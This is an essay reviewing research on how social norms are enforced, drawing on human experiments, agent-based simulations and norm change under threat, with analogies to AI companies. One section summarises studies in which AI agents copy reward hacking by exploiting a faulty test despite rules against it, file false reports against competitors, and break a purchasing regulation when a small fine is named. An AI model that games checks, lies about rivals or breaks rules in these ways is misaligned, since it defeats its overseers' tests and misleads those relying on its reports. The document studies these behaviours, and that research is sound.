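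A penalty that is smaller than the cost of complying poses another problem. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, studied such penalties in a trust game with 418 people. An investor could send 4 or 8 units to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount. The investor could then ask for half of the tripled amount back. In some conditions, a trustee who returned less than half after such a request lost 5 units. A trustee who had received 12 units would then keep 7 by returning nothing and 6 by complying. With 24 units, the trustee would keep 19 by returning nothing and 12 by complying.

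Some participants also learned either that most people in an earlier session had returned at least half, or that most had thought trustees should. Neither the penalty nor the information increased returns on its own. The penalty did increase returns when participants also learned what others thought trustees should do, but only with the smaller sum. With the larger sum, combining the penalty with information about what others had done could make trustees return less. Follow-up experiments suggested that people did not think the information applied to such a large sum, and that at least some saw the penalty as unjustified.

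Most criticism of AI companies is probably weak in this sense, since it harms a company less than delaying a major release would. If the trust game is a guide, critics would do best to ask for inexpensive precautions and cite evidence that people think companies ought to take them. Telling a company that most of its rivals publish test results could backfire if the company thinks its own model is much more expensive to test than theirs.

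Bicchieri and colleagues cite research in which weak penalties increased contributions when group members had chosen them, because the choice showed that members were willing to contribute. By that reasoning, AI companies might take a modest penalty more seriously if they agreed on it among themselves. But the students in the blue and green experiment also chose their own penalties, and used them to protect the old norm. Self-imposed penalties probably help most when the people who set them already want to follow the new rule.

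### Confrontation and gossip in daily life

Laboratory games usually involve strangers and offer only one kind of punishment. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 Dutch adults to report norm violations every day for two weeks, and collected 1,507 reports. Participants had gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted them in 35% and avoided them in 35%, sometimes doing more than one of these. When participants were present at the violation, they confronted the offender about as often as they gossiped (43% and 46%).

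These rates are much higher than in the Quebec experiment, where people chose to do nothing 73% of the time. The Dutch participants described things they had noticed and disapproved of, often involving family, friends or colleagues, while those in Quebec imagined scenes with unnamed people. Confrontation was also much rarer in the Dutch study when a stranger had wronged another stranger. The worked example's high rate of punishment may therefore be reasonable for close colleagues but too optimistic for people who barely know each other.

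Victims, more powerful people, and people who valued the offender confronted offenders more. Victims and onlookers were about equally motivated to punish, but victims were much more likely to do so. Participants gossiped more about violations they considered morally worse, and were slightly less likely to confront the offender about them, perhaps because they feared retaliation. The study is based on self-reports, and these correlations don't establish what caused the responses.

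This suggests that, in the example of the analyst's unchecked market report, a colleague who has to rebuild the report will probably complain to the analyst, while colleagues who only hear about it will tell one another. A junior employee who thinks an executive has approved a dangerous release has reason to gossip instead of objecting, both because the executive has more power and because the matter is serious. The executive may then never hear the objection.

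Many people avoid punishing others if it costs them money. In the economic games analysed in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, the most common strategy was never to punish. Of the people who did this, 72% said they would have reduced someone's bonus for free but did not want to pay to do it. Some may also have worried about their reputation or retaliation, even though the games were anonymous. The strict side may therefore have many more sympathisers than enforcers, and making it easier to object could increase enforcement without changing anyone's mind.

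### Who has the right to punish

People may also hold back because they think punishing is somebody else's job. Eriksson, Strimling and Ehn (2013), in *Ubiquity and efficiency of restrictions on informal punishment rights*, gave 528 people from around the world three scenarios about selfish behaviour: a child has eaten the sweets meant for two families' dessert, a nurse arrives very late and leaves the others with extra work, and a student makes a mess in a shared flat. Respondents typically thought that only one party in each scenario had the right to punish, respectively the child's parent, the head nurse and a roommate. They thought it inappropriate for the other family's parents, a nurse with a degree from a prestigious school or a visitor to do so.

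Metanorms like Axelrod's, which require people to punish, seem uncommon in everyday life. Across four surveys, Strimling and Eriksson found that norms about punishment mostly restrict it and seldom require it. In some experiments, players who had punished others received more punishment and fewer rewards than players who hadn't. People tend to think better of uninvolved third parties who punish, possibly because the experiment gives these players a special role.

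A manager or a safety team has such a role inside an AI company, but it is less clear who has it towards the company as a whole. Executives may see outside critics as visitors complaining about the state of somebody else's flat. Critics could reply that they are more like roommates, because everyone has to live with the consequences of a dangerous release. If people judge AI companies as they judged these everyday cases, critics may have to win that argument before their criticism has much effect.

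In the 57-country study, Eriksson and colleagues found that people everywhere thought sanctions more appropriate the more they disapproved of the original behaviour. Differences between countries were consistent across violations, whether or not a shared resource was at stake. Désilets and colleagues point out that people in 26 of the countries rated verbal confrontation the most appropriate response, while people in Canada and the United States generally preferred inaction. If the consistency across violations extends to AI, a country's existing customs would be a reasonable first guess at how people there will respond to careless AI use.

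These customs can shift when people see others behave differently. The Quebec participants, who punished more after watching others punish, also used the kind of punishment they had seen most more often. Each participant saw 22 responses, 15 of which were of one kind (gossip, exclusion or confrontation). Because those responses concerned different violations, participants had apparently learned a general rule about how to respond.

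A visible group of critics could therefore recruit other critics as well as put pressure on the people they criticise. The form of the criticism might spread too, so that employees who see colleagues resign in protest become more likely to consider resigning. But all the participants saw mostly punishment, with no comparison group that saw mostly inaction. It is also much easier to make a derogatory remark in a questionnaire than to a colleague.

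### Laws and perceived norms

A strict minority can also try to get a law passed. Besides imposing penalties, a law may change what people think others approve of. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, tested this with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. They used vignettes about actions subject to legal thresholds, because two almost identical acts, such as driving slightly below and slightly above a speed limit, can fall on different sides of the law. They found that laws can change perceived norms, and the result held across different samples and ways of measuring norms.

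In an earlier version of the research with about 800 people, Lane and Nosenzo found that laws often, but not always, influenced norms, and that the strength of the effect varied between scenarios. Outside the laboratory, Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2020) used daily surveys from around the time that Britain introduced its first COVID-19 lockdown. In *How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms*, they concluded that the law drastically changed how people perceived the norms on social distancing. Most of the effect arose because people treated the law as evidence of what others thought.

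A law requiring safety tests for powerful AI models might therefore strengthen the norm even before anyone enforced it. It could also give critics the shared standard that made weak penalties effective in the trust game. But a legal threshold may make conduct that only just stays within the law seem more acceptable. If the law applied only to models above a certain size, a company that released a slightly smaller model untested could say it had complied, and critics might find it harder to persuade others that it had done wrong.

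## Experiments with populations of AI agents

AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, now often work in groups and build on one another's output. Researchers have begun to adapt the experiments on human norms to such groups. The results are direct evidence about the agents but only indirect evidence about office workers or AI companies, and weaker evidence about them than experiments with people provide.

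### Learning from public sanctions

In an early example, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that start without any norm and learn one by observing who punishes whom. The agents are small neural networks, not language models, and they learn by trial and error to score points in a simple video game. In one game, 16 agents live among red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of all the berries, so the group does best if it plants only one colour. Agents score by eating berries, not by planting them, and half of them score double for red while the other half score double for green. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and tends to turn grey when it eats. Agents can zap one another, and a second zap soon after the first takes 10 points from the target.

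Agents punish one another by zapping, which takes away points. Every agent can see a record of all zaps, and of every time one agent could have zapped another and didn't. It uses this record to train a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the group is to punish another agent in view. An agent then gets a bonus for zapping if the estimate is at least 50%, and a penalty twice as large if it is lower. The classifier therefore mainly guides whom agents punish. Agents learn to comply because being zapped loses them points, and they learn this more easily once everyone punishes the same things.

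Groups with the classifier converged on one berry colour more often than groups without it, and earned more even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They punished about as often in this game and more often in a second one, about cleaning up pollution, so the gain came from better-targeted punishment. But the colour a group settled on depended on chance events early in training, because public sanctions amplified whatever the group first happened to punish. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

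The norm also proved fragile. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier partway through. When they let it keep learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early and then quickly fell. They could not establish why. One possibility is that once nobody breaks the norm, the classifier sees no more examples of punishment and forgets what to punish, so the old conduct returns. Another is that agents still zap some cooperators at random, and the classifier learns to treat cooperation as an offence. If people forget in a similar way, a norm could weaken because everyone had been following it. New employees who had never heard anyone criticised for sending out an unchecked chatbot report might not know that their colleagues would object.

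Practice at enforcement may help to prevent this. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) gave similar agents a choice of 24 kinds of berry. One kind was poisonous, but only after a delay, when it cut the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. Groups without rules never learned to avoid it. Groups did learn when eating it was taboo and agents could earn points by zapping offenders. They avoided it even better when the researchers added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry, and they also stopped relapsing into indiscriminate punishment. The researchers suggest that the silly rule gave agents more chances to learn how to punish, and that this skill carried over to enforcing the taboo on the poisonous berry.

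The extra taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training, possibly because punishing harmless conduct is wasteful once everyone has learned the important rule. By analogy, a trivial rule such as labelling every AI-drafted memo might give office staff practice in objecting to careless AI use while the norm is new, but become a nuisance later.

Neither experiment explains why agents would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off, which was the difficulty in Axelrod's simulation. Vinitsky and colleagues give agents a bonus for punishing, and in the berry game a justified zap earns a net 15 points. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), agents automatically apply the group's sanctions, which can then steer the group towards any behaviour. A strict minority can't count on others being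 willing to punish and agreeing on what to punish.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Language models can settle on a convention without punishment or further training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had them play a version of the naming game that Centola and colleagues had tried with people. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies of a model each pick a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group. For three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents agreed on one of ten letters within about 15 rounds. A group of 200 also reached agreement.

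Some letters won far more often than others. When the only options were Q and M, a fresh copy of Llama 3 showed no clear preference, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias arose during play because the models reacted differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed it.

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could overturn an established convention.

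| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the 25% found among people. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. The models are hard to compare because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and the researchers ran only three trials with them. All four models are also several generations old. The difference between the last two columns is more informative because it shows that the tipping point depends on which norm the minority wants to replace. A tiny minority may be enough to move a group in the direction it already tends to drift, but may fail to move it the other way. As in the human naming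 game, though, neither option takes more work than the other.

Group size also matters. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), interaction can amplify the biases of individual models, override them or create new ones, and the effect does not grow steadily with the number of agents. A trial with a few agents may therefore be a poor guide to a large deployment.

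Whether the change lasts after the committed agents leave is a separate matter. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents what everyone else in the group thought and asked for their own opinion. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

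½ × {1 + tanh[*β* × (*m* + *h*)]}

where *m* is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose that *β* is 2 and a campaign has persuaded 90% of a group to adopt an opinion, so *m* is 0.8. If the model is slightly biased against that opinion (*h* = −0.2), each agent still chooses it with a probability of 92%, and the new majority sustains itself. If the bias is stronger (*h* = −0.4), the probability is only 83%, so support falls below 90% and continues to fall. At this level of conformity, the majority lasts only if the bias against it is weaker than about 0.27.

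Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 permanently changed the group's opinion on how to classify gender. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents, but the group returned to its original view once they were withdrawn. This reversal resembles the case in the worked example where people change their conduct but not their preference, although in these experiments strong conformity can sustain the new opinion after the minority leaves. However, the agents had nothing at stake and only had to state an opinion.

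### Reports and removals among competitors

Agents that compete have a motive to misuse sanctions. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates three kinds of competition. In one, agents market products on social media and simulated users vote for their posts. In another, pairs of chatbot services answer the same request and users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake whose stock can collapse. Every agent's instructions contain rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half of the agents are "bad". In some runs, their underlying model was trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code. In others, they are instructed to win aggressively or to abuse the reporting system.

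Detection depends on agents reporting one another. The penalty is removal, after which an agent earns nothing. When every report led to removal, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. But in the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, because a rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone.

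AI companies also have a motive to accuse their rivals falsely. But they have more reason to single out the real offender if a rival's careless release could bring disaster or harsh regulation on the whole industry.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports in 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Their score measures how well removals distinguish violators from compliant agents. A score of 1 means the removals were no better than random.

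| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the accusation first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As above, but the system removes the accuser if the check fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | Reports from unreliable accusers count for less | 1.25 | 7.65 |
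| Escalating reputation | As above, but each further false report does more damage | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating version gives an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / [3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)]

where *k* sets how heavily false reports count. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the system runs a check once that score reaches 2/3. One newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone. With *k* at 3, an agent with two confirmed and two false reports has a reputation of 0.29, so three such agents have to accuse the same target. After ten of each, its reputation is 0.07. Under the simpler reputation rule it would still be 0.52, which lets an agent hide false accusations among true ones.

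Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, though no mechanism was best in all of them. Removing failed accusers worked very well against agents instructed to lie, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. Under the reputation rules, a false accuser loses influence but stays in the game.

This supports judging critics of AI companies by their record instead of punishing them for a single error. But the agents had written rules that a checker could compare with their conduct, whereas critics of a model release often disagree about what the rule is. The scores also show which agents were removed, but not whether the threat of removal made the others more careful.

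### The spread of cheating

Agents can also copy violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified and forbade working around the test, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

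When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once a teammate's cheat appeared as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work, even though the instructions still contained the rule against cheating. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat, much as people who see a violation go unpunished take it as a sign that the norm is weak.

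Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and showed every agent the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem in the same networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents were given a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

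Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did when an honest teammate had posted a warning in the team chat, and only 2 did after two warnings. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. If the same holds for people, critics would do better to speak up before a manager approves careless work or a company completes a release, because approval counteracts their criticism.

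Models differ greatly in how readily they copy cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different order. When agents could refer to ten programs from a cheating teammate, an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. A low rate can also mean that a model couldn't work out how to cheat. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes continued down a chain of agents after the original cheater had left, but across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted it. This suggests that a rule is easier to keep when people can see how to succeed without breaking it.

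### Sanctions that publicise the violation

Onlookers learn from a public sanction that somebody disapproves of an act, but also that somebody did it, and sometimes how. Vaid's experiments separate these effects better than most studies of people can. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

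Out of 100 agents, about 4 would cheat after seeing honest work, 68 after seeing a penalized cheat, and 96 after seeing an accepted cheat. Announcing the penalty therefore prevents 28 violations compared with leaving the acceptance in place. More troubling, showing the cheat along with its penalty adds 64 violations compared with showing only honest work. These figures come from separate experiments with the same model, so they are only a rough guide. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

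Two explanations fit these results. Agents may take the acceptance as permission, or they may learn a method they lacked from the cheat. The second explanation matters most for offences that take some skill. If a firm circulates an account of how an analyst got an unchecked chatbot report past its quality review, colleagues learn the method as well as the rule. The firm could instead announce the penalty without describing the method. AI companies need no instructions to release a model without safety tests, but when a rival is criticised for doing so, they may still learn that others skip tests and survive.

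The audit line also specified no penalty and contained no threat to the agents reading it. Yet naming a penalty can reduce compliance if the penalty is small. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 language models each acted as a purchasing assistant under a regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Ten of the models always complied when the prompt only stated the requirement. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the 12 models and did not change in the other five. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 100% to 34%.

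The fine equalled the saving, and an offender would probably never pay it, so the prompt in effect set a low price on breaking the rule. The finding resembles a result from the human trust game, where a weak penalty could backfire. News that an AI company lost a few customers after a reckless release might likewise reassure a rival considering one.

### Generalising from agents to people

Like the formal models, the berry games show that a mechanism could produce a shared norm, not that human norms arose this way. Comparing a simulation with human data is a stricter test. *Punish and Voice* designed agents whose willingness to cooperate depended on their own payoffs and on how salient the norm was, then ran them through the same three conditions that people had faced in a laboratory. A match with the human data makes the explanation plausible, but other explanations might match equally well.

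When language models behave like people in these experiments, it is hard to tell what the similarity means. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about conformity and punishment, so they may reproduce human patterns without sharing the causes, such as the fear of losing a salary by resigning or a friend by complaining. Ashery and colleagues found that conventions among models form spontaneously and tip abruptly, broadly as they do among people, but also found collective biases that may be peculiar to the models. They argue that such differences call for care in using agents to predict how human norms would respond to a pandemic or a war.

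The number of agents can also be misleading. About 16,000 of Vaid's 20,111 agents were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. That many copies give a precise estimate of how the model behaves, but far less variety than 16,000 people would. The theory of asymmetric punishment starts from differences between strict and lax people in human groups, but a population of identical copies has no stricter minority unless the researchers add one.

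The evidence applies more directly where agents do the work themselves. If a consulting firm has agents draft and check its reports, the record of what earlier agents got away with may affect the next report as much as the firm's written rules do. The firm can also edit that record, which it can't do with its employees' memories.

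## What threat, crisis and disorder do to norms

Strimling and colleagues proposed asymmetric punishment to explain why many societies became stricter about violence and hygiene over several centuries. If stricter minorities usually prevailed, everyday norms should still be tightening, but over the past twenty years some have tightened and others have loosened, mostly by small amounts. Some researchers argue that danger in a crisis makes people enforce norms more, and others that fear and disorder make people abandon them. None of this research concerns AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

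### Whether norms drift towards strictness

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated on a six-point scale how appropriate each of 15 behaviours, such as eating or flirting, is in each of 10 situations, such as at a funeral or on a bus. This gave ratings for 150 everyday norms. The researchers could compare the ratings for 12 of the behaviours with a survey from 2000–2003, and their main comparison covers 22 societies.

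On average, norms became more permissive by only 0.03 points. The average conceals larger changes in both directions:

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
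| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |

Norms on talking, singing and bargaining hardly changed. The researchers also asked people what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly object to. Norms became stricter for behaviours that people called inconsiderate or vulgar, although cursing itself became slightly more acceptable. The researchers had expected growing individualism to make people less tolerant of inconsiderate conduct but more tolerant of vulgarity. They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others.

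These results count against a general drift towards strictness, but the asymmetry theory predicts tightening only where lax conduct is more threatening than strict conduct. Someone who wears headphones on a bus threatens nobody, so the theory doesn't predict that this norm will tighten. Stricter norms on vulgarity fit the theory better than the researchers' own prediction does, since indecent conduct can provoke disgust. But such a fit is easy to find once the results are known. The survey measured neither threat nor punishment, and a change in values could explain most of the pattern equally well. A proper test would classify norms by how threatening people find each kind of breach before checking which ones had tightened.

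The survey also suggests how a norm might loosen without a contest between strict and lax people. Across the 150 norms, people rated behaviour as more appropriate the more common they thought it was (a correlation of 0.84). People may do what they consider appropriate, or they may come to approve of what they often see. If the second explanation is at least partly right, chatbot use will become more acceptable as a result of spreading. A norm against *careless* use could still hold, or even tighten, as long as people see carelessness as inconsiderate towards the client or colleague who has to deal with the mistakes.

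### Why threat might tighten norms

According to the theory of tightness and looseness, groups that often face famine, disease or invasion need more coordination, and so develop stronger norms and punish deviance more. Cross-country surveys support the link, as Andrighetto and colleagues note, but a correlation cannot show that threat caused the stronger norms and punishment. Roos, Gelfand and colleagues therefore built a model in which they could vary the threat and hold everything else constant (*Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*, 2015).

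De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, explain how it works. Simulated agents on a grid play a public goods game with one another. Some always contribute, some never do, and opportunists contribute only if their neighbours' reputations for punishment make it worthwhile. Agents may punish defectors, cooperators, everyone or nobody. Each punishment takes 1.5 points from the target and 0.5 from the punisher. Every agent also receives 30 points from the environment, and a threat reduces this income for everyone. An agent with *p* points in total has an evolutionary fitness of

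1 − e^(−0.1 × *p*)

Agents with higher fitness are more likely to pass on their strategies. Because the fitness curve flattens as *p* rises, one extra point adds about twelve times as much fitness to an agent with 5 points as to an agent with 30. When threat is low, agents who never enforce the norm do nearly as well as those who do, so many strategies survive. When threat is high, small differences in payoff determine which strategies spread. In the simulations, high threat made agents who punished defectors more common, and cooperation rose.

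A threat also makes the losses from punishing matter more. Punishers presumably gain overall because they make nearby opportunists contribute and then share in the proceeds. A critic who bears the whole loss and receives little of the benefit would be worse off under threat.

The threat in this model is also unrelated to anyone's conduct, so it resembles a drought more than an accident that somebody caused. Roos and colleagues obtained similar results for norms of coordination, where agents only need to do the same thing. The model therefore gives a reason why people under threat would enforce some norm more strongly, but not why that norm would be the more careful one. Employees of an AI company that fears bankruptcy might enforce a norm of thorough testing or a norm of never delaying a release.

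Some experimental evidence supports the theory. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, cooperation norms strengthened when a group faced a high risk of collective loss and weakened when the risk fell. In that experiment, unlike in the model, cooperation reduced the danger.

### Why fear might loosen them

Norbert Elias, whose account of the civilising process inspired the asymmetry theory, also described how that process can reverse. Delmotte and Majastre (2017) summarise his reasoning in *Violence and Civilité*. Medieval knights could act on aggressive impulses because no authority could stop them. As rulers gained a monopoly on force, daily life became safer and more predictable, and people gradually learned to restrain themselves. Their self-restraint continued to depend on that safety and predictability. Elias argued that civilising and decivilising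 processes often run side by side, and that in Germany the decivilising processes came to outweigh the civilising ones, culminating in Nazi atrocities.

Linklater (2015) infers in *Social Standards of Self-Restraint in World Politics* that restraints on violence can break down quickly when people fear for their security or survival. The danger is greatest between states, because no higher power can punish a state that breaks the rules.

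This interpretation of history is hard to test because fear, economic collapse and weak government tend to arrive together, so a historian cannot easily tell which of them loosened the restraints. Elias offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. In his view, peace within states developed alongside increasingly destructive wars between them, because people followed one code towards fellow citizens and another towards enemies. Linklater describes a more extreme double standard in the colonies, where Europeans ignored limits on violence that they observed among themselves. A frightened group may therefore tighten norms among its own members while abandoning restraint towards everyone else.

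Like states, competing AI companies have no single authority over all of them. If the comparison holds, fear of a rival could make employees stricter about secrecy and loyalty and less concerned about risks to the public. Such a company would have strong norms internally, but its conduct would look reckless to outsiders.

Harsh punishment also has a different meaning in each account. *Elias, Punishment, and Decivilization* (Pratt, 2005) describes harsher criminal punishment in the main English-speaking countries as partly a decivilising trend. In the theory of tightness, harsh punishment is a sign of strong norms. A rise in punishment is therefore poor evidence for either account until we know what people are punishing and how they treat the offenders. If colleagues abuse an engineer for one careless use of a chatbot, the norm on AI may be tightening, the norm on how to treat colleagues may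 be failing, or both.

### Weak ties and people who leave

Disorder can also weaken enforcement by separating people who used to depend on one another. A second model by De and colleagues, of punishment by uninvolved third parties, places 1,000 agents in a network. The more neighbours an agent has, the weaker its tie to each. In each generation, agents may swap places with randomly chosen others, which represents people moving away. Punishing takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target. Third-party punishers became common only when ties were strong and agents seldom moved.

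In this model, third-party punishers gain because nearby agents see that they punish and therefore cooperate with them. A cluster of punishers creates a cooperative neighbourhood and benefits from it. If agents keep moving, the punisher bears the burden of enforcing good behaviour, but others get the benefit.

For example, suppose that confronting a careless office colleague is as unpleasant as losing an hour, and that the colleague's improved work then saves the critic ten minutes a month. The critic gains only if they keep working together for more than six months. If there is a 10% chance each month that one of them leaves the team, they can expect about ten more months together, so the confrontation is worthwhile. At 25% a month they can expect only four, so the critic is better off saying nothing.

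People seem to consider how easily others can switch partners when they decide how much to punish. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners*, participants who thought people around them could easily form new relationships paid less to punish a partner. The association was weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.14 among 487 people), though somewhat stronger when the partner had defected.

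Mobility can also help sustain norms. In *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017) let punishers choose between punishing defectors and moving away from them. When punishing was very costly, a moderate tendency to move helped punishers survive. This result probably differs from the earlier model's because agents in that model moved at random, while these could move to escape defectors. An employee who can easily find another job may likewise be more willing to criticise their current employer.

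Mobility can also change which norms people uphold. In the experiment reported in *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, participants could reward one another for cooperating. Compared with participants whose movement was restricted, those who were free to move between groups had 78% lower odds of rewarding cooperation that helped only one group, and they rewarded cooperation between groups more. Engineers who often change employers may therefore weaken each AI company's norms while strengthening the profession's.

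### Visible disorder

People can also infer from their surroundings that nobody enforces the rules. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested this in the Dutch city of Groningen. They attached flyers to bicycles parked by a wall with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33% of cyclists dropped the flyer, and when it had graffiti on it, 69% did. In another experiment, an envelope visibly containing a five-euro note stuck out of a mailbox. It was stolen by 13% of passersby when the mailbox was clean and 27% when it had graffiti on it. Signs that people had broken one norm made others more likely to break a different one.

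Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, found that violations of one norm encouraged violations of others, but only when little was at stake. So if a firm's internal memos contain chatbot text that clearly nobody has checked, employees might start to skip other small checks. Such memos are less likely to lead executives to release a dangerous model, because executives have much more to lose and other information to go on.

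### Tighter norms with less cooperation

A group can become tighter and less cooperative at the same time. Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, model people who either cooperate or defect, and who also state publicly which they believe is right. Each person's payoff is

(1 − *ψ*) × material payoff + *ψ* × norm payoff

where *ψ* is the weight the person gives to norms. The norm payoff rewards people for acting as they say one should, and for stating beliefs that match what others say or do. People copy those who do well, including how much weight they give to norms.

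The measure of tightness multiplies the chance that two people state the same belief by the chance that one person's conduct matches another's stated belief. If everyone in an industry says companies should test their models, but only half of the companies do, tightness is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. If everyone later says that testing is unnecessary and nobody tests, tightness rises to 1. The norm would have fully reversed, and by this measure the new lax norm would be stronger than the old strict one.

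In the simulations, raising the cost of cooperation relative to its benefit increased tightness, reduced cooperation and often split the population into two groups. In one example, about 65% of people cooperated almost always, whatever they gained or lost by it, while most of the others almost never cooperated and gave norms almost no weight. If safety testing became more expensive, a few AI companies might similarly keep doing it on principle while the rest stopped and disregarded the norm.

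The model offers only a limited explanation of how both accounts could be right, because nobody in it punishes anyone. Greater tightness therefore means that conduct matches stated beliefs more closely, not that enforcement is stricter. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its abstract and figures show tightness rising in a harsher environment, but one sentence in its results says it falls. The outcome depends on what gets worse. When Zimmaro and colleagues raised the costs and benefits of cooperation together, tightness and cooperation both declined.

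### Which norms changed in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to see what a sudden threat does to real norms. Before examining their data from 43 countries, Andrighetto and colleagues predicted that cultures would become tighter and that people would punish more. The slight declines described earlier therefore came as a surprise. The full results were:

| Measure | Change from 2019 to March–July 2020 |
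|---|---|
| Situations, out of six, in which people should wash their hands | Rose from 4.07 to 4.50, and in 41 of 42 countries |
| Tightness | Fell from 1.90 to 1.81; no significant change in 35 of 43 countries |
| Frequency of punishing norm-breakers, from 1 to 5 | Fell from 3.00 to 2.96 |
| Norms on other conduct, such as wearing headphones at a funeral | No consistent change |
| Metanorms | No significant change overall; approval of exclusion rose slightly and approval of gossip fell slightly |

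Handwashing norms strengthened more, but the overall tightness of norms fell more, where people feared the disease more. The strictness of government measures predicted neither change. Fear may have strengthened the handwashing norm while loosening norms in general, but the associations were small and do not show that fear caused either change. People who stay at home also see fewer people break norms, which could explain part of the fall in punishment.

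A companion study of the same period, *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term*, found that broad values such as individualism and traditionalism stayed stable while hygiene norms became much stronger.

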